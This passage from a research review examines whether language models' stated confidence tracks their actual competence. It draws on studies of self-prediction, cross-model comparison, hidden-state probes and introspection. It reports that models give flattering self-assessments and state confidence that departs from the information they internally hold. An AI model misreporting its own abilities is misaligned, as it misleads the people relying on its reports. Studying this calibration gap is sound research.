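Here self-assessment changed while competence barely changed, so self-assessment clearly failed to track competence. But those ratios compare two trained versions, so they don't show how much of the gap came from making one model less confident and how much from making the other more confident.

A system's own past results are the best of these sources, but they describe only the system that produced them. Kim and Moon showed models 15 of their earlier answers to each kind of task, marked right or wrong. The average error in predicted accuracy fell from 22 to 12 percentage points. When the same answers were unmarked, the error fell only to 19 points, so most of the improvement came from the marks.

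Kim and Moon then trained three models on accuracy records and tested them on kinds of task left out of training. The models' self-assessments followed the accuracy level in the record, even when the record was another model's. Models trained on their own records predicted their average accuracy to within about 2 points. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B, when trained on the weaker GLM-4.6V-Flash's record, underrated themselves by 7.5 and 9.1 points. GLM-4.6V-Flash, when trained on a stronger model's record, overrated itself by 7.6 points.

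The predicted error is therefore a lag, with the report still describing the old system after its ability changes. Training on the record can itself cause the change. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) trained four models on records of their own behaviour and found that this altered the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before the training.

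### General self-descriptions

When someone asks a model what it is good at, it has no particular question to start solving, so learned expectations can influence its answer most. The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024, was an early large test of what models know about themselves. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) describes it as having seven categories of task and over 13,000 questions. The questions cover facts about the model and its relation to other things, as well as predictions of its own behaviour. A model can learn many of these facts in tuning, for example that it is a language model. Such facts stay true when the model gets better or worse at history, so questions about them can't show whether its self-assessment would change too.

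Later studies compared self-descriptions with measured performance and mostly found a poor match. Kim and Moon took pairs of visual tasks and checked whether each model had predicted lower accuracy on the one it was worse at. The open models did so for 52% of pairs, weighted by the size of the true gap. When asked directly which task they would do better on, they were right only 42% of the time. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an average accuracy of 86%, close to its true 87%, but the task it expected to be worst at was one of its best, at 94%. Twenty-two of 27 open models expected to count 21 to 50 objects about as accurately as one to three.

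These models lacked a good general theory of which tasks are hard, as well as a good self-model. Ranking the tasks by other models' average accuracy would have picked the harder one 94% of the time. The system in the invented example, which had accurate general expectations, would have done far better than these models.

Blandfort and Pawar tested 12 models on nine kinds of behaviour, including how accurate they were in different academic subjects. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their measured behaviour, and 0.06 for academic accuracy. The correlation for academic accuracy rose to 0.29 when the models were asked which of two subjects they would do better in. The models' answers to the same questions about capable AI agents in general predicted their own behaviour at least as well.

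Answers were more flattering when the question was about the model itself rather than AI agents in general. Predicted rates of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower, and predicted academic scores were higher. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that nearly all the models it compared rated themselves towards the "knowledgeable" end of the scale.

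Blandfort and Pawar suggest why general self-descriptions are so weak. A model's certainty about one answer can be present in the computation that produces that answer, but no single computation contains the model's success rate across thousands of history questions, so the model can state that rate only if it has learned it as a fact. They haven't tested this interpretation directly, but it fits the way trained models adopted the accuracy level in whatever record they were given.

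### Three models and long multiplication

An informal experiment posted on a forum in 2026 seems to show a model underrating itself in the way that training on old text would produce. The experimenter gave Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash twelve multiplications, ranging from three-digit to fourteen-digit numbers, to solve without code or a calculator. In the main runs, Claude's stated confidence fell from 92% for three digits to 3% for seven digits and below 0.5% for eight or more. It solved the first four problems and gave up on the rest.

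The experimenter then told Claude that another copy had solved all twelve problems, and told it to attempt every one, use two methods and make the results agree. Claude got all twelve right while still putting its chance of success on the six hardest below 1%. The one fourteen-digit product published with the experiment is correct.

Confidence from the plain request should not be compared with success under the longer instructions, because the conditions differ. Under the plain request, Claude's twelve confidence estimates add up to about 2.3 expected successes, and it had four. This is mild underconfidence, though its decision to give up may have caused some of the failures. The result is stronger under the longer instructions, where Claude solved all six of the hardest problems. If its chance of solving each one had really been below 1%, the probability of solving even one of the six would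 have been below 6%. Unless code was running unseen, its confidence was badly wrong for this task under these instructions.

The results for the other two models are much weaker. Both sometimes produced huge products instantly and could not show their working, and the experimenter could not rule out hidden code. The post also reports that all three models underrated themselves more than a thousandfold on the hardest problems. But it gives GPT-5.2's ordinary range of confidence as 53% to 99% and Gemini's as 30% to 100%, so the claim can't come from those figures. Each condition had only four runs, and the experimenter discarded one as an outlier.

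The experiment also cannot establish why Claude's confidence was low. Old text about failed multiplications is one plausible cause. But Claude may also have taken the question to be about answering immediately, without writing out the steps, in which case a very low figure could be right. Claude put its chances on a nine-digit multiplication at 0.1% when asked only to rate them, and at 15% to 25% when told that it would then have to do one. Mentioning the attempt may have changed which task it was assessing.

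A better version of the test would disable code execution, state how much working is allowed, and use dozens of problems at each length. It would also ask the model how well a typical language model from 2023 would do. If the model gave itself and the older system the same low chance of success, its low self-estimate would be more likely to come from old training text.

### Is the contrast only one of degree?

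People also judge themselves partly from general beliefs. Someone who says "I'm bad with names" may be repeating an old opinion instead of checking their memory. Liu and colleagues describe a similar distinction in psychology between knowledge about one's own abilities and experiences during a task, such as the feeling of knowing an answer. The objection is that if human self-knowledge mixes the two, it is unfair to dismiss a model's self-assessment for resting on learned expectations.

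The objection is right that most self-assessments are probably mixtures, but it doesn't make the distinction useless, because the mixture can be measured. Suppose a system's confidence is

$$c = w\,s + (1-w)\,e$$

where *s* is the chance of success that its present state indicates, *e* is its learned expectation and *w* is the weight on its present state. A hidden change to the system moves *s* and leaves *e* alone. If the internal signal is accurate, *w* then equals the earlier ratio of change in confidence to change in accuracy. It is 0.25 if accuracy in history falls from 90% to 50% and confidence from 90% to 80%. A poor signal would also keep confidence from moving, so a low figure could mean that the system ignores its state or that it reads it badly.

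Šekrst makes a related reply about feelings. People also learn how to talk about feelings, but independent evidence indicates that their reports depend on the states they describe. It is fair to hold models to the same standard, which requires evidence beyond a fluent or accurate report.

### Does the report express the system's best estimate?

The other objection is that training may have shaped the model's report without changing the underlying estimate. In preference training, raters choose between two texts and can't see the model's internal states. A model could therefore have good information about its chances of success and still output "95%" or "I can't do that" because raters liked such replies. If its self-assessments then failed to follow its competence, the error would be in the report rather than the estimate.

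Kim and Moon found some support for this. They had models answer five questions of each kind, without feedback, and averaged the probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers. After removing what other models' accuracy could predict, these averages had a correlation of 0.26 with the models' accuracy across tasks, compared with 0.12 for the advance predictions. The information may have appeared only once the models began solving, so the difference doesn't show that they had a better estimate in advance and failed to report it. But the confidence they reported right after answering had a correlation of only 0.13, so it barely reflected the information available by then.

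This objection changes little for someone deciding whether to rely on a model's stated confidence, but it matters for claims about self-models. Before concluding that a model has no information about its abilities, a tester should also look at its choices and answer probabilities. In the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the models' choices largely agreed with their overconfident estimates, which is evidence against those models, at least, having better estimates than the ones they stated.

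Another reply is to reward accuracy instead of manner, as CALIBER's squared-error reward does for confidence stated after answering. If a model's true chance of success is *q* and it states *p*, its expected reward is

$$1 - q(1-p)^2 - (1-q)p^2 = 1 - q(1-q) - (p-q)^2$$

which is highest when *p* equals *q*. Under this reward, the best-paid report and the best estimate are the same. But the training also gives the model a long record of its past successes and failures, so the more accurate report may come from a better learned expectation.

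## Whether a model's confidence is about itself or about models in general

A cross-model comparison tests whether a model predicts its own results better than another model does from the same evidence. Any model can learn that language models often get long multiplications wrong, but a model needs some information about itself to predict better than other models which multiplications it will get wrong. The studies in this section concern predictions of whether answers are correct. Researchers also run this comparison on predictions of a model's behaviour, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no advantage for self-prediction there.

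### The same questions, a different model

Two models that answer the same questions usually fail on partly different ones. Comparing them therefore varies competence while keeping the questions, and any cues in them, the same. Like the hidden retraining in the earlier example, this tests whether confidence tracks competence, but it doesn't risk damaging a model's ability to report its confidence. If confidence tracks competence, the two models' confidence should differ on the questions where their results differ. The rule "history 90%, law 30%" fails this test because it gives both models the same confidence on any given question.

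Average confidence is little help, because one model may just be readier to say it is sure. It is better to compare how well each model predicts individual results. Suppose models A and B learn from the same records of past results, and each then predicts both its own results and the other's. Write *S*(A→B) for how well A predicts B's results, measured for example by AUROC. The average advantage of self-prediction is

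$$\tfrac12\bigl\{[S(A\to A)-S(B\to A)]+[S(B\to B)-S(A\to B)]\bigr\}$$

Each bracket compares two predictors on the same target, so it doesn't matter if one model's results are easier to predict. If A is the better predictor overall, its lead raises the first bracket and lowers the second, and the two effects cancel. A tester who ran only half the comparison could mistake A's general skill for self-knowledge.

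### Llama and Qwen predict each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran the full comparison with Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, two open models of similar size. They recorded which MMLU questions each model answered correctly, then trained both models on about 10,000 of these results. In training, they gave each model the name of a target model and a question, and asked whether the target would answer it correctly. They used the probability of "yes" as the measure of confidence and tested it on about 3,500 other questions.

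In one condition, the predictor also received the target's answer. This favors the more accurate model, because a predictor that can answer the question correctly can check the target's answer against its own. Qwen2.5-72B gets 83.5% of MMLU right and Llama3-70B gets 78.3%, so Qwen could judge Llama's answers better than Llama does even if Llama had good self-knowledge. Withholding the answer removes most of this advantage.

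| Target | Predictor | Accuracy, answer withheld | AUROC, answer withheld | AUROC, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 77.6% | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 83.1% | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 82.8% | 0.732 | 0.784 |

The two models predicted each target with almost the same accuracy when the answer was withheld. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about whether they will be correct.

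The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this, because always predicting "yes" would have been about 78.3% accurate for Llama and 83.5% for Qwen, and none of the four trained predictors was more accurate than that. Their AUROC scores are more informative, since a constant "yes" would score 0.5. By the formula above, the AUROC advantage of self-prediction was 0.01 with the answer withheld and −0.02 with it shown.

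Two pairs of smaller models had advantages of 0.005 and 0.009 with the answer withheld, so all three pairs showed a slight advantage for self-prediction. But Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC for predicting its own results was 0.719 in one of the smaller-model comparisons and 0.730 in the other, a difference about as large as the advantages in those comparisons. The results are good evidence against a large advantage, but they can't rule out a small one.

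Xiao and colleagues also compared five small models without any training. The average AUROC was 0.685 when models predicted their own correctness and 0.694 when they predicted another model's. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five models, but it predicted its own correctness less well than that of the other four.

### One predictor for many models

If predicting success depends mostly on knowing which questions are hard, records from many models should help predict the success of any one of them. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the results of eight models, with the answers shown, and called the trained model a Generalized Correctness Model. It predicted Qwen3-8B's own correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's results. The general predictor learned from eight times as many results, so the comparison isn't a clean test of self-knowledge.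 But the general predictor is closer to the well-informed outside predictor that the AQE subtraction lacks.

The table compares the general predictor with predictors trained specifically on the new model or new set of questions.

| New condition | AUROC: general / specific | Calibration error: general / specific |
|---|---|---|
| New model: Phi-3-mini | 0.876 / 0.853 | 0.017 / 0.026 |
| New model: Qwen3-32B | 0.877 / 0.876 | 0.029 / 0.022 |
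| New questions: TriviaQA | 0.896 / 0.895 | 0.105 / 0.023 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the predictor transfers better across models than across datasets. This is true of the level of its confidence, but its ranking of answers transferred equally well to TriviaQA. Using 5% of the new data to adjust the level cut its calibration error there to 0.031.

A predictor that works on a model it wasn't trained on must rely on the question, the answer and general knowledge. Even for models it was trained on, removing the model's name lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847, in a version given the question and the chosen option but not the full reply. Part of the predictor's accuracy comes from general knowledge of the right answers. But the general predictor was still about two percentage points more accurate than the model-specific ones when it was given no answer, which would be expected if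 the same questions tend to be hard for different models.

### Twenty models say yes or no

Trained predictors can learn things that a model's ordinary confidence doesn't reflect. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, instead compared the confidence that 20 models stated without special training. The models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each question, a model briefly explained its reasoning and then said whether it could answer correctly, yes or no.

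The questions came from six benchmarks. SQuAD is normally a reading test, but Moran and Whiting removed the passages, which made it a test of remembered facts. They also removed the answer options from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The others were LegalBench (clauses in contracts), MATH and Omni-MATH (competition mathematics), and SciCode (scientific programming).

They were looking for what they call individuated metacognition, a model's ability to judge its own chances of answering a question correctly, without attempting it, in a way specific to that model. They first asked how far the models' yes and no answers reflected a shared ranking of the questions.

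Suppose model A says yes to 80 of 100 questions and model B says yes to 50:

| | B says yes | B says no |
|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 50 | 30 |
| A says no | 0 | 20 |

The models disagree on 30 questions, and the ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.5. But B never answers yes when A answers no. This would happen if both models ranked the questions in the same order of difficulty and A answered yes more readily.

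Tetrachoric correlation corrects for the difference in readiness. The calculation works like this:

1. Assume that each model has an underlying signal for every question, that these signals follow a bell curve, and that the model says yes when the signal is above its threshold.
2. Set each threshold from the model's share of yes answers. A's threshold has 80% of the curve above it, and B's has 50%.
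3. Find the correlation between the two signals that would make both models say yes as often as they did.

Here both answer yes to 50 questions, the maximum possible, so the tetrachoric correlation is 1. It would be 0 if both had answered yes to 40, the number expected by chance (0.8 × 0.5 × 100).

Repeating this for every pair of models gives a grid of correlations. Factor analysis can then identify a few shared scales, called factors, that could explain the correlations. If one factor explains most of them, the models rank questions in much the same way. To see how large a factor could be by chance, Moran and Whiting shuffled each model's answers across questions and repeated the analysis.

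| Benchmark | Share explained by largest factor | Share explained by next factor |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 55% | 29% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 17% |
| SciCode | 37% | 18% |
| LegalBench | 36% | 31% |
| Omni-MATH | 36% | 21% |
| MATH | 25% | 12% |

On the factual questions, a single scale of difficulty describes the answers fairly well. The second-largest factor on SQuAD seems to be mostly an artefact of models that answer yes to nearly everything or no to nearly everything, since their correlations with other models are very noisy. A single scale describes the LegalBench answers less well, because the two largest factors are almost equal and both are larger than in the shuffled results.

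The method fits the mathematics and programming questions poorly. On SciCode and Omni-MATH, the grid contains combinations of correlations that no set of bell-curve signals could produce. Moran and Whiting therefore treat the factor results on all three reasoning benchmarks as exploratory.

### Can one small model imitate the others?

Pareto AI, the company behind the study, described a related experiment in *LLM Metacognition*, which covers an earlier stage with 19 models and only SQuAD. The researchers calculated the average difference between the internal activations of a small model, Mistral-7B, when it said yes and when it said no. The more of this difference they added, the more readily the model said yes. With one amount chosen for each of the 19 models, Mistral-7B matched their answers on roughly 80% of the questions. The best amount also followed each model's threshold closely (R²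 = 0.78).

This fits a shared scale, but both figures are weaker evidence for one than they seem. Two models that each say yes to 90% of questions will agree 82% of the time even if their answers are unrelated, so 80% agreement means little without knowing how often each model says yes. The link between setting and threshold is also nearly automatic, because the setting changes how often Mistral-7B says yes, and the threshold is calculated from how often the other model says yes.

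### When two models disagree about their chances

If models succeed on the same questions, their self-assessments will be similar when they are accurate. The models' results largely follow a shared scale, with one factor explaining about 68% of the variance on SQuAD, so the shared scale in their self-assessments doesn't by itself count against self-knowledge.

Moran and Whiting therefore ask whether a difference in confidence predicts a difference in results, a property they call pairwise calibration. In the example above, there are 30 questions to which only A says yes. Suppose that exactly one of the two models answers correctly on 12 of them. If A's confidence reflects its own abilities, A should be the correct one on most of these 12, perhaps 10. If A is just more willing to say yes, the split should be closer to 6 and 6.

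Kendall's τ summarises this over all questions for each pair of models. It runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when differences in confidence are unrelated to differences in results. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, both tiny but larger than expected by chance.

Even these values may not come from self-knowledge about particular questions. If A is the better model overall and also says yes more often, it will win most of the 12 without any information about them individually. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MATH. They conclude that Claude's judgements of its own chances fit Gemini's results about as well as Claude's own.

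Moran and Whiting also compared the real τ values with values from shuffled data. They shuffled each model's questions but kept each confidence judgement with its result, so each model stayed as well calibrated as before, but the models no longer found the same questions hard. The shuffled values were much higher on most benchmarks, which they take as evidence that almost all calibration is shared across models.

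Some of that gap would appear even if all the information were private. Suppose two models' results correlate at 0.5, and each model's confidence correlates at 0.4 with its own results and depends on nothing else. The difference in the models' confidence would then correlate with the difference in their results at 0.40 in the shuffled data but only 0.29 in the real data. The result for models of similar accuracy is better evidence because it doesn't rely on comparing real data with shuffled data.

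Moran and Whiting asked one or two representative models on each benchmark for their confidence 20 times and used the share of yes answers. They compared that share with the average of single answers from all the models. The group average predicted correctness better in six of seven cases, for example with an AUROC of 0.750 against 0.622 for Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD. This helps in choosing which confidence to trust, but it doesn't show that Haiku lacks private information. An average over many models is less noisy than one model's judgement, and some of the other models are more capable. To find out whether Haiku has private information, Moran and Whiting would have needed to test whether its own confidence improves the prediction once the group average is known.

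### Solving while assessing

MATH seemed to be the exception. Its average τ was 0.072, but τ exceeded 0.3 for several pairs of models, and the relationship remained among models of similar accuracy.

Moran and Whiting then divided the models into those trained to reason at length before answering and those without that training. The relationship appeared mainly in pairs with one model of each type, where the median τ was 0.129. It was not statistically significant in pairs of the same type. The explanations revealed the reason, which was that the reasoning models were often solving the problem when asked only whether they could.

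To count these cases, Moran and Whiting wrote a set of rules that flagged an explanation if it had at least three of five features:

- phrases that announce a result, such as "therefore" or "which gives"
- mathematical notation
- words for calculation, such as "substitute" or "simplify"
- numbered steps
- more than 120 words

Because the rules require three features, they don't flag a model that merely says a problem involves integration. Moran and Whiting acknowledge that the rules are rough. The rules also can't detect solving that the model does in reasoning the tester doesn't see.

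Confidence based on an attempt can still track competence. If someone asks whether you can do a sum and you work it out before saying yes, your answer is reliable. But answering this way takes as much work as doing the sum, so it doesn't help you decide whether to start. It also doesn't show that you knew you could do it beforehand.

Moran and Whiting are less convincing when they say that two reasoning models should show no relationship because both are calculating instead of assessing themselves. If each model bases its confidence on its own attempt, the models' confidence should differ where their attempts turn out differently, and that difference should predict which model succeeds. Perhaps the reasoning models solved so many of the same problems that too few differences remained to detect the relationship. Solving while assessing probably explains much of the MATH result, but the missing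 relationship between reasoning models doesn't confirm that explanation.

An attempt also reveals more in mathematics than in factual recall, because a calculation can get stuck or produce a contradiction, while a wrong date can come to mind as easily as the right one. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that average confidence in invented answers was 0.84 before reasoning and 0.76 afterwards, higher than for the other kinds of error at both times. Confidence was lowest for failures of reasoning.

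### Testing only the questions on which models differ

Agreement between models makes private information hard to detect. Suppose models A and B each get 70 of 100 questions right. Both are right on 60, only A is right on 10, only B is right on another 10, and neither is right on the remaining 20.

Suppose a predictor can recognise these three groups but cannot tell which model will be right when only one is. It gives high confidence to the 60 questions both models get right, low confidence to the 20 both get wrong, and medium confidence to the 20 only one gets right. Its AUROC for A's results is 0.976, so perfect self-knowledge would add only 0.024. On the 20 questions only one model gets right, however, the predictor's AUROC is 0.5, while perfect self-knowledge would score 1.

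Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Masked by Consensus* to look for private information in models' hidden states. They tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics questions, and added the larger Qwen3-32B in a further check. Pairs of models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics questions.

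For each target model, they trained simple classifiers (probes) to predict whether it would answer correctly, using hidden states recorded at the end of the question, before any answer. One probe used the target's own states. The others used another model's states for the same question but were still trained to predict the target's correctness. On the full question sets, the target's own states had no consistent advantage, in line with Xiao and colleagues.

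Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes, without retraining them, only on disagreement sets, the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, one model is right whenever the other is wrong, so a retrained probe could have learned to reverse the other model's signal.

The table shows the AUROC of the probe on the target's own states minus the AUROC of the best probe on another model's states, averaged over layers. The results come from the check that included Qwen3-32B.

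| Target | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Mintaka | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.034 | +0.025 | +0.023 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.018 | +0.020 | +0.032 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.015 | +0.015 | +0.016 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.022 | +0.015 | 0.000 | −0.009 |

A model's own states had a small advantage on nearly all the factual comparisons, but none on MATH and no consistent advantage on GSM1K, a set of school mathematics problems.

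### How large is the private part?

The headline advantage of about 5% on facts is not five percentage points of accuracy or AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

$$\frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{own}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{other}}}{1-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{other}}}$$

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the difference of 0.034 is 6.8% of that distance, so the other model's states must have scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. With the best layer instead of the average, the scores were about 0.48 and 0.56. Even Gemma's own states were not much better than chance at predicting which model would win.

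The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and became reliably positive from about the tenth to fifteenth layer. Models seem to retrieve facts in those layers, so this pattern fits a memory signal. Much of the signal also comes from the names and nouns in a question. When Ashuach and colleagues kept only those words, probes retained 54% to 75% of their advantage over chance on the factual sets.

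If the probe on A's own states predicts A's success better than the probe on B's states does on the disagreement set, the gap is evidence that at least one of the two models has private information, but not necessarily both. Suppose B's hidden states indicate whether B knows an answer. Over all questions, this helps a probe predict A's success, because the two models usually succeed together. On the disagreement set, where only one model succeeds, the same signal leads the probe to predict the wrong result for A, which lowers its score. A's own probe could then score higher even if A's states contained no private information.

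Marking errors could also contribute. Ashuach and colleagues marked factual answers by searching them for an accepted wording. If this method mismarked a random 3% of each model's answers, about a quarter of the apparent disagreements would be false. A probe might learn that the target's usual phrasing is marked wrong on certain kinds of question, a pattern that is specific to the model but unrelated to its factual knowledge.

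Kadavath and colleagues' earlier check of P(IK) also used a disagreement set, made up of trivia questions that only one of two models got right. The small difference it found supports the new result, because P(IK) also came from a predictor trained on the model's internal state.

### Present inside the model, absent from its report

Shared difficulty across models is enough to reconcile the results of Xiao and colleagues with those of Ashuach and colleagues. Neither group found a consistent advantage across all questions, and only Ashuach and colleagues separately tested the questions on which models disagreed.

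It can't explain Moran and Whiting's result, because pairwise calibration already depends on questions where models differ. They found almost no advantage on factual questions, while Ashuach and colleagues found a small one. The most natural explanation for both findings is that a model can have some information about its own chances of being correct that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

Several results make this plausible. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that a probe on reasoning models' internal states beat their stated confidence on every measure. The probe was trained only on TriviaQA but stayed well calibrated on another set of factual questions, where the calibration error of stated confidence more than doubled. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* also found that probes beat stated confidence on facts, logic and mathematics. *Not One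 Belief* (2026) cites work by Miao and Ungar in which the internal direction that predicted accuracy was nearly at right angles to the one behind stated confidence, so changing one would have little direct effect on the other.

But a probe that beats stated confidence may only be better at recognising hard questions. To show that the unreported information is private to the model, a researcher has to compare it with information from other models. Kim and Moon did this for the answer probabilities described earlier, which partly followed each model's particular strengths and weaknesses on visual tasks. Other models' answer probabilities on the same questions had an average correlation of only −0.01 with those strengths and weaknesses. GPT-6 Luna's own answer probabilities had a correlation of 0.78 using all the questions, while its stated predictions had a correlation of −0.03.

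*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates the two another way, by comparing two answers from the same model to the same question. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to a prediction of whether an answer was right if the prediction already included the question's difficulty. But they could still help tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

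The explanations models write before judging themselves also contain information that their self-judgments don't use. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier on features of the question and of the model's explanation, such as its length and the number of hedging words. For Gemini Flash on LegalBench, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.788, while the model's repeated yes or no answers scored 0.474. Features of the question alone scored 0.662, so only part of the gain came from the explanation. The classifier had also learned from the model's past results, which the model itself did not have.

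### What remains in conflict

It is still unclear whether stated confidence lacks the private information or whether a yes-or-no answer is too crude to reveal it. Moran and Whiting's cross-model comparison used one yes-or-no answer per question, and reducing confidence to two options could easily hide an internal signal worth 0.02 of AUROC. Ashuach and colleagues also probed open models of up to 32 billion parameters, while most of Moran and Whiting's models were larger commercial systems whose hidden states outsiders can't read.

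Kim and Moon's results from before a model starts solving a task don't match those of Ashuach and colleagues. A probe of the models' hidden states at that stage revealed little about weaknesses particular to each model, although answer probabilities during solving did reflect them. The difference may be because Kim and Moon's probe concerned broad kinds of visual task instead of single facts. A model's hidden states might contain information about whether it remembers a particular date, but not about how well it reads charts.

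It is also uncertain what the internal signals represent. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examined answers that the model had misjudged. Probes trained to detect correctness often ranked wrong answers that the model accepted above right answers that it rejected. The probes seem to have learned to detect the model's judgement of its answer, which is usually correct. Such a signal is specific to the model, but it fails to track competence on errors the model doesn't detect. Lu's cases involve judging an answer, so they bear less directly on Ashuach and colleagues' probes, which read only the question.

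The disagreement about facts is partly about definitions too. Moran and Whiting exclude confidence that comes from exercising the ability in question. But remembering a capital city may take only a single pass through the network, and the signal Ashuach and colleagues found appears at about the depth where that retrieval seems to happen, so it could be a by-product of starting to answer. A tester can separate the assessment from the attempt in a long calculation by asking for the model's confidence first and not letting it work through the problem beforehand, but when the model is recalling a single fact, there may be no earlier stage at which it could assess itself.

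A more direct test would compare two models of similar accuracy on questions that only one of them gets right. Before each model answers, researchers would record its hidden states and its stated confidence on a fine scale. They would then record the probability it gives its answer. If the hidden states predicted which model would succeed but the stated confidence did not, the models would be failing to report information already present in their hidden states. If only the answer probability predicted which would succeed, the information would first appear during the attempt.

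## Predicting one's own behaviour and betting on one's own answers

A model needs only information about itself to predict what it will answer, but judging whether that answer will be correct also requires information about the world. Testers can check a predicted answer by running the model, without an answer key or disputes over marking, so several groups have looked for self-knowledge in this way. Success would show that a model can have information about itself that others lack. It would not show that the model's confidence follows its competence, because a model can correctly predict that it will name Sydney as the capital of Australia without recognising that this is wrong.

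### What counts as introspection

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, define introspection by privileged access. A model introspects on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. In one of their examples, a model correctly reports that it is bad at three-digit multiplication. If its training included many bad marks for such problems, another model could reach the same conclusion from that data, and the report is only a learned expectation. Without such feedback, the report could be introspection. In practice nobody gives the second model all the first one's training data, so Binder and colleagues used a large sample of the first model's behaviour instead.

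Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, set a less demanding standard, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. They had Gemini write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini cannot do, so the description probably came from the way people write about poetry.

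Their positive example is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. At a low setting, Gemini wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and inferred from how plain the sentence was that its temperature was low. At a high setting, it wrote something much stranger and inferred that its temperature was high. The setting caused the report by way of the sentence, but anyone reading the sentence could have made the same guess. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* tested this more systematically.

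In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models did. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the models' reports in that study followed the style of the text rather than the actual temperature setting.

The looser definition is often enough for someone deciding whether to trust an answer. A model that rereads its work, notices a contradiction and lowers its confidence is responding to a real problem, even if any careful reader would have noticed it too. The stricter definition matters when someone is choosing between asking the model itself and asking a second model.

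Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that an introspecting model must represent its internal states as states, as well as have privileged access to them. Privileged access alone is not enough, because a model uses its internal states for everything it does. For example, a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a hidden state grew too large. The rule would be accurate and would use information that outsiders lack, but it would not be monitoring the state in the paper's sense.

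Singh and colleagues re-examined two kinds of experiment. In one, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own hidden states. Classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so the task did not require access to the hidden states. In the other, from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added the pattern for a concept to Claude models' activations, and the models sometimes noticed. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported tampering in these trials too, so they may have detected only that something was unusual.

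### Predicting a property of the answer

Binder and colleagues gave models a hypothetical prompt and asked questions about how they would respond, such as "What would be the second character of your response?" They also asked whether the answer would be an even number or would favour the option that brought in more money. Asking about a property of the response stops the model from simply answering the prompt inside the question. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

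The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, drawn from six sets of prompts, and then had it predict its behaviour on six other sets. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers also trained each model on the same number of examples of another model's behaviour.

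| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Its own predictions | The other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Llama predicted its own behaviour about 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, and the average advantage for self-prediction across the two models was 14.8 points. GPT-4o's greater capability cannot explain this, because each model predicted itself better than the other did. A shortage of examples doesn't seem to explain it either, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, had an advantage of only 0.8 points.

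Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given "Near the summits of Mount", a model might arrive at "Fuji" partway through its layers and use the remaining layers to pick out its second letter, "u". This would be the behavioural equivalent of solving while assessing. It would also explain where the models failed, because a model can't compose a whole review in the single pass that produces one token. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they predicted the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response.

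The advantage also disappeared on a more practical task, predicting whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change the model's answer. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, the trained models improved at predicting their own tokens, a task that resembled their training, but did not improve consistently on the other tasks. They also got no better at coordinating with copies of themselves.

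### When the behaviour changes

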